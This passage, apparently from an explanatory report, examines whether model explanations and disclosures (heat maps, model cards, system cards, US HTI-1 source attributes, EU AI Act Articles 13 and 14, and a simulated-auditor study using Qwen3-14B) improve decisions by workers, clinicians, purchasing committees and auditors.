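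| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps improved the factory workers' performance by about one standard deviation, more than ten times the average effect of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without the heat map. Most workers with heat maps also did better than the model alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

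The radiologists, by contrast, improved because they raised fewer false alarms with the heat map, on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of 14. They did not find more lesions, and they overruled slightly fewer of the model's mistakes. Judging by its accuracy, the model was wrong about only about five boards and five X-rays, so the results for overruling it depend on very few images.

This kind of explanation suits visible defects because the worker can compare the highlighted spot with the faultless board and see whether a part is missing, without knowing how the model works. Even people recruited online, with no factory experience, improved by 6.3 percentage points. The result fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. But radiologists may still be unsure what a highlighted spot is, and judges can't check in advance whether someone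 will commit a crime.

Even in the factory, when the heat map highlights nothing, the worker still has to search the whole board for defects the model may have missed. The two experiments also differed in model accuracy and participants, so the ease of checking may not fully explain why factory workers gained more. Defects and lesions appeared in 14% of the images, more often than these professionals normally see them.

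### Should professionals be free to overrule the model?

The factory workers who saw only the score would have been more accurate if they had accepted every prediction. They lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct predictions. In Allegheny County, however, the freedom to overrule the model probably protected some children from the effects of a software fault.

Discretion in applying a score can also introduce bias, beyond any in the score itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced a risk score. Judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the score more closely.

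Critics of risk scores object that the models learn from past decisions that may have been unfair. The Colorado model predicts officials' decisions to remove children to foster care, and it relies heavily on a family's past contact with child protection. A family that the authorities have watched closely may therefore get a high score partly because of that scrutiny. Some US states have held back from using such tools because of concerns about bias. Defenders reply that unaided professionals are biased too, and that statistical models have often predicted outcomes better than experts.

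The Colorado trial partly supports both sides. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar. This comparison is uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were Black and some groups had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills also calculated that if the county had simply investigated the children with the highest scores, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the score, as critics would expect.

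The researchers conclude that teams with the score would outperform the model alone. The evidence for this is stronger on fairness than on children's safety. To estimate harm under the model's decisions, they had to assume how much an investigation helps, and the other assumptions they chose favoured the model. Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did slightly better than the estimate for the model, but the difference could be due to chance.

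A county could compromise by letting teams decide most cases but requiring an investigation above a certain score. This might help teams that don't otherwise see the score. Among children with a score of 20 whom these teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, later harm among the children with a score of 20 whom they didn't investigate was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average, although this figure is based on few children. Teams that could see the score were therefore already investigating most of the children whom a mandatory rule would have protected, and the rule would mainly have added visits to families whose children were at little more than average risk.

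## Do documents about a model help those who approve, buy or audit it?

Before a nurse or social worker sees a risk score, someone else has decided the model is good enough to use. A regulator may have cleared it, a hospital committee may have bought it, and an auditor may check it later. They make few decisions, but each can affect thousands of cases. They need information about the whole model, such as how often it is wrong and for which people.

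### Model cards, labels and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a model. The card lists the model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, the data used to develop it, and its accuracy for different groups of people. This information should help a developer or buyer decide whether the model suits a particular purpose.

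In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, similar to the label on a medicine. It describes how the model works, where it has been tested and how accurate it was, and gives directions for use and warnings. It is meant to help clinicians decide when to act on the model's output and when to disregard it. Sendak and colleagues did not test whether the label changed anyone's decisions.

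AI laboratories publish system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages, when they release general-purpose models. The cards cover tests of the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, as well as its misbehaviour and the company's safeguards. They also give the company's reasons for releasing the model, which outsiders can use to judge that decision. They are less useful to a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, because the laboratory has not tested the model on the hospital's patients or in its software.

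### What a table of subgroups should change

Suppose a vendor's model card for a deterioration alert contains this table. The figures are invented.

| Patients | Deteriorated | Flagged in time | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without kidney failure | 950 | 760 | 80% |
| With kidney failure | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 788 | 79% |

A rival product has the same rate of false alarms and flags 75% of deteriorating patients, whether or not they have kidney failure. The first product has better overall figures, but the rival would be the better choice for a kidney centre where 40% of the patients who deteriorate have kidney failure. The first product flags 80% of deteriorating patients without kidney failure and 56% of those with it, so at this centre it would catch about 70% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 56%).

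The table helps this hospital because it changes which product the hospital chooses. It would not help a hospital that has few kidney patients and would choose the first product anyway, or one whose records system works with only one of the two.

The 56% figure comes from only 50 patients, and its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 69%. Across the kidney centre's patients, the first product might therefore catch between 65% and 76%. The committee could reasonably ask the vendor for results on more kidney patients before signing.

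Even a very large table would describe only the vendor's patients. The kidney centre's patients may be sicker, or its staff may order blood tests at different times, and either could change the model's accuracy. To check, the hospital could run the model for some months without showing anyone the scores. If the true sensitivity is about 70%, the hospital would need about 320 deteriorating patients to measure it to within five percentage points. If 2% of patients deteriorate, that means about 16,000 admissions, which a small hospital may not have in a year. The hospital would still not know whether staff will act on the alerts; in the MARS-ED trial, an accurate score changed one treatment plan in 644.

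### What the rules require

The main US disclosure rule for predictive tools is about to end. It applies to federally certified health record software, which more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use, according to National Law Review. Since January 2025, developers who include a predictive tool in such software have had to supply 31 facts about it, called source attributes. Those listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include who funded the tool, its intended use, the uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to access a plain-language version from the software. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule was meant to let users judge whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe.

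In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that removes this requirement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on 28 December, when developers' duty to manage the tools' risks also ends. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give providers more choice. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria.

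ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients. When it first proposed removing the cards, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it, and some replied that the cards' real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. This is a good reply, because a card that clinicians rarely open may still be useful to a committee. But neither argument shows whether the cards led committees to buy better tools.

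A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, so a developer who wants the exemption still has a reason to supply some of this information. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that a rule against discrimination is the only federal safeguard left for tools outside FDA review.

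Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply clear instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

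These articles were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Guides that say the obligations take full effect by 2027 may therefore be out of date.

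| Rule | Must someone supply information? | Must readers understand it? | Must decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rule, until 28 December 2026 | Yes, 31 source attributes | No, but it must be in plain language | No |
| US certification rule, afterwards | No | No | No |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Yes, enough for a professional to review the advice | Review must be possible | No |
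| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, instructions for use | They must be clear enough for users to interpret the output | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, as far as oversight needs it | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits | No |

Article 14 comes closest to requiring overseers to understand the model, but a provider could satisfy it through design and training without showing that overseers catch more mistakes. This matters because clinicians in Jabbour's trial still followed a biased model's advice when heat maps revealed its flaw.

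*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) argues that EU law gives patients grounds to seek an explanation of a model's advice but doesn't define what makes an explanation meaningful. The law's older protection applies only to decisions made solely by machines, so having a doctor make the final decision may weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. Ankolekar proposes judging explanations by whether patients can afterwards answer basic questions, such as how confident the system is and what the alternatives are. This test would be stricter than the present rules, but it would measure patients' understanding, not the quality of their choices.

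### What readers do with facts about a model

Technical training doesn't guarantee that readers will interpret model information correctly. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools to look for common problems in a data set and a model, and surveyed 197 data scientists. The tools were SHAP and a display of a type of model simple enough for people to see how each input affects the prediction. Participants often trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

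The study weakens the assumption that a hospital is safe as long as an expert has looked at the documents. It doesn't show that a purchasing committee would misread a model card, because charts of this kind are harder to read than a table of accuracy figures.

Accuracy figures can also serve mainly to reassure readers. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues on grading brain tumours, in which clinicians trusted a model more after they saw its performance figures. The added trust was appropriate if they had trusted the model too little before, as people did in Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment. A test with both a good model and a poor one would reveal more, because readers who use the figures properly should come to trust the first more and the second less.

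Jackson and colleagues found that explanations of a single case worked better than explanations of the model as a whole, on one measure in each of two studies. This is weak evidence against model cards. One of the studies, the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, compared a box on the patient's own X-ray with a typical image of the disease, which is very different from a model card.

Nobody in these experiments had to choose a model. In all 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, people made decisions about patients, such as diagnosing a disease or prescribing a drug. The closest evidence on real choices of models comes from software developers. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among the most often left blank. They also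 added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards. The cards may have influenced which models people chose, but the rise in downloads doesn't show that people chose models better suited to their work.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving hospital committees a choice between two products, as in the kidney example, where the better one depends on the hospital's patients. Randomly chosen committees would see the full card, and the rest only a sales summary. The researchers would then count how many in each group chose the right product for their hospital. Committees that chose the product best for the kidney centre, regardless of their own patients, would have read the card without using it.

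### An audit with a simulated reader

Auditors can't always see a model's training data, but they may want to know what the model learned from it. Guo and colleagues tested their method of valuing information on a small version of this task. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. In each test, the auditor saw a piece of text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether that model was toxic.

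Some auditors also saw short descriptions of the one to five features that were most important for that text. Features are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, which the researchers had identified using a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

All the auditors were simulated. Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, made every judgement. It had also written the feature descriptions.

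| Features shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| 2 | 0 (−1 to 7) |
| 3 | 2 (1 to 3) |
| 4 | 3 (2 to 4) |
| 5 | 4 (3 to 5) |

Features beyond the third added little useful information. An ideal reasoner who saw only three features could achieve about 96% of the possible improvement. The simulated auditor fell well short of that, but it kept improving when it saw a fourth and fifth feature. Guo and colleagues conclude that it was failing to use information it already had, and suggest training as a remedy. The extra features may have helped by repeating the same evidence in a form that was easier to recognise.

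The comparison is flawed because the language model was instructed to act as a security analyst only when it was also given features. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the language model had the same role when it saw one or two features and did no better. But a fair test would use the same instructions with and without features.

A gain of 4 points may also understate the benefit to a real audit, in which the auditor would examine many texts from the same model. If an auditor judges 60% of single texts correctly and goes with the majority verdict over 25 of them, the auditor would be right about the model 85% of the time. At 64% per text, that would rise to about 93%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but an auditor who misunderstands a feature is likely to make the same mistake repeatedly.

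A simulated reader can show that a document contains usable information and that some reader can extract part of it. It can also help researchers discard poor designs before they pay people to test them. It can't show how human auditors would behave, because they may get tired, skip the descriptions or trust them too much, as Kaur's data scientists did with their charts. Qwen3-14B may also have followed its own descriptions more easily than another reader would. If an organisation plans to use a language model as its auditor, though, testing that model directly tests the real reader.

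### Reasons for disclosure besides better decisions

Disclosure could be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve most readers' decisions, because a card is a record of what the vendor promised. If the alert later misses half of the hospital's deteriorating kidney patients, the hospital can compare this with the card and hold the vendor to account.

Public documents can also be useful even if few people read them. One researcher who notices that a vendor tested its tool on only 50 kidney patients can warn every hospital that uses the tool. A developer who must publish results for kidney patients also has a reason to test the model on them.

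A pilot scheme in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, shows what outside scrutiny can reveal. In six states, software helps decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments before patients receive them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Nonalgorithmic reports that the software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the total rose to 84% after clinicians' review, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. Software can be designed to pass doubtful requests to a person, so this isn't necessarily an error rate. But part of the vendors' pay comes from savings on denials, which gives the public good reason to want the figure.

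These numbers describe what happened when people used the software, so a model card written before the pilot could not have contained them. Accountability therefore also requires records of use, including cases where staff overruled the model.

Of the benefits of disclosure, the US change most threatens the ability to compare products. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) likened the required information to a nutrition label, which is useful partly because every product must list the same kinds of facts. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. If each vendor privately discloses different facts to each customer, buyers and researchers will not easily be able to compare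 products.
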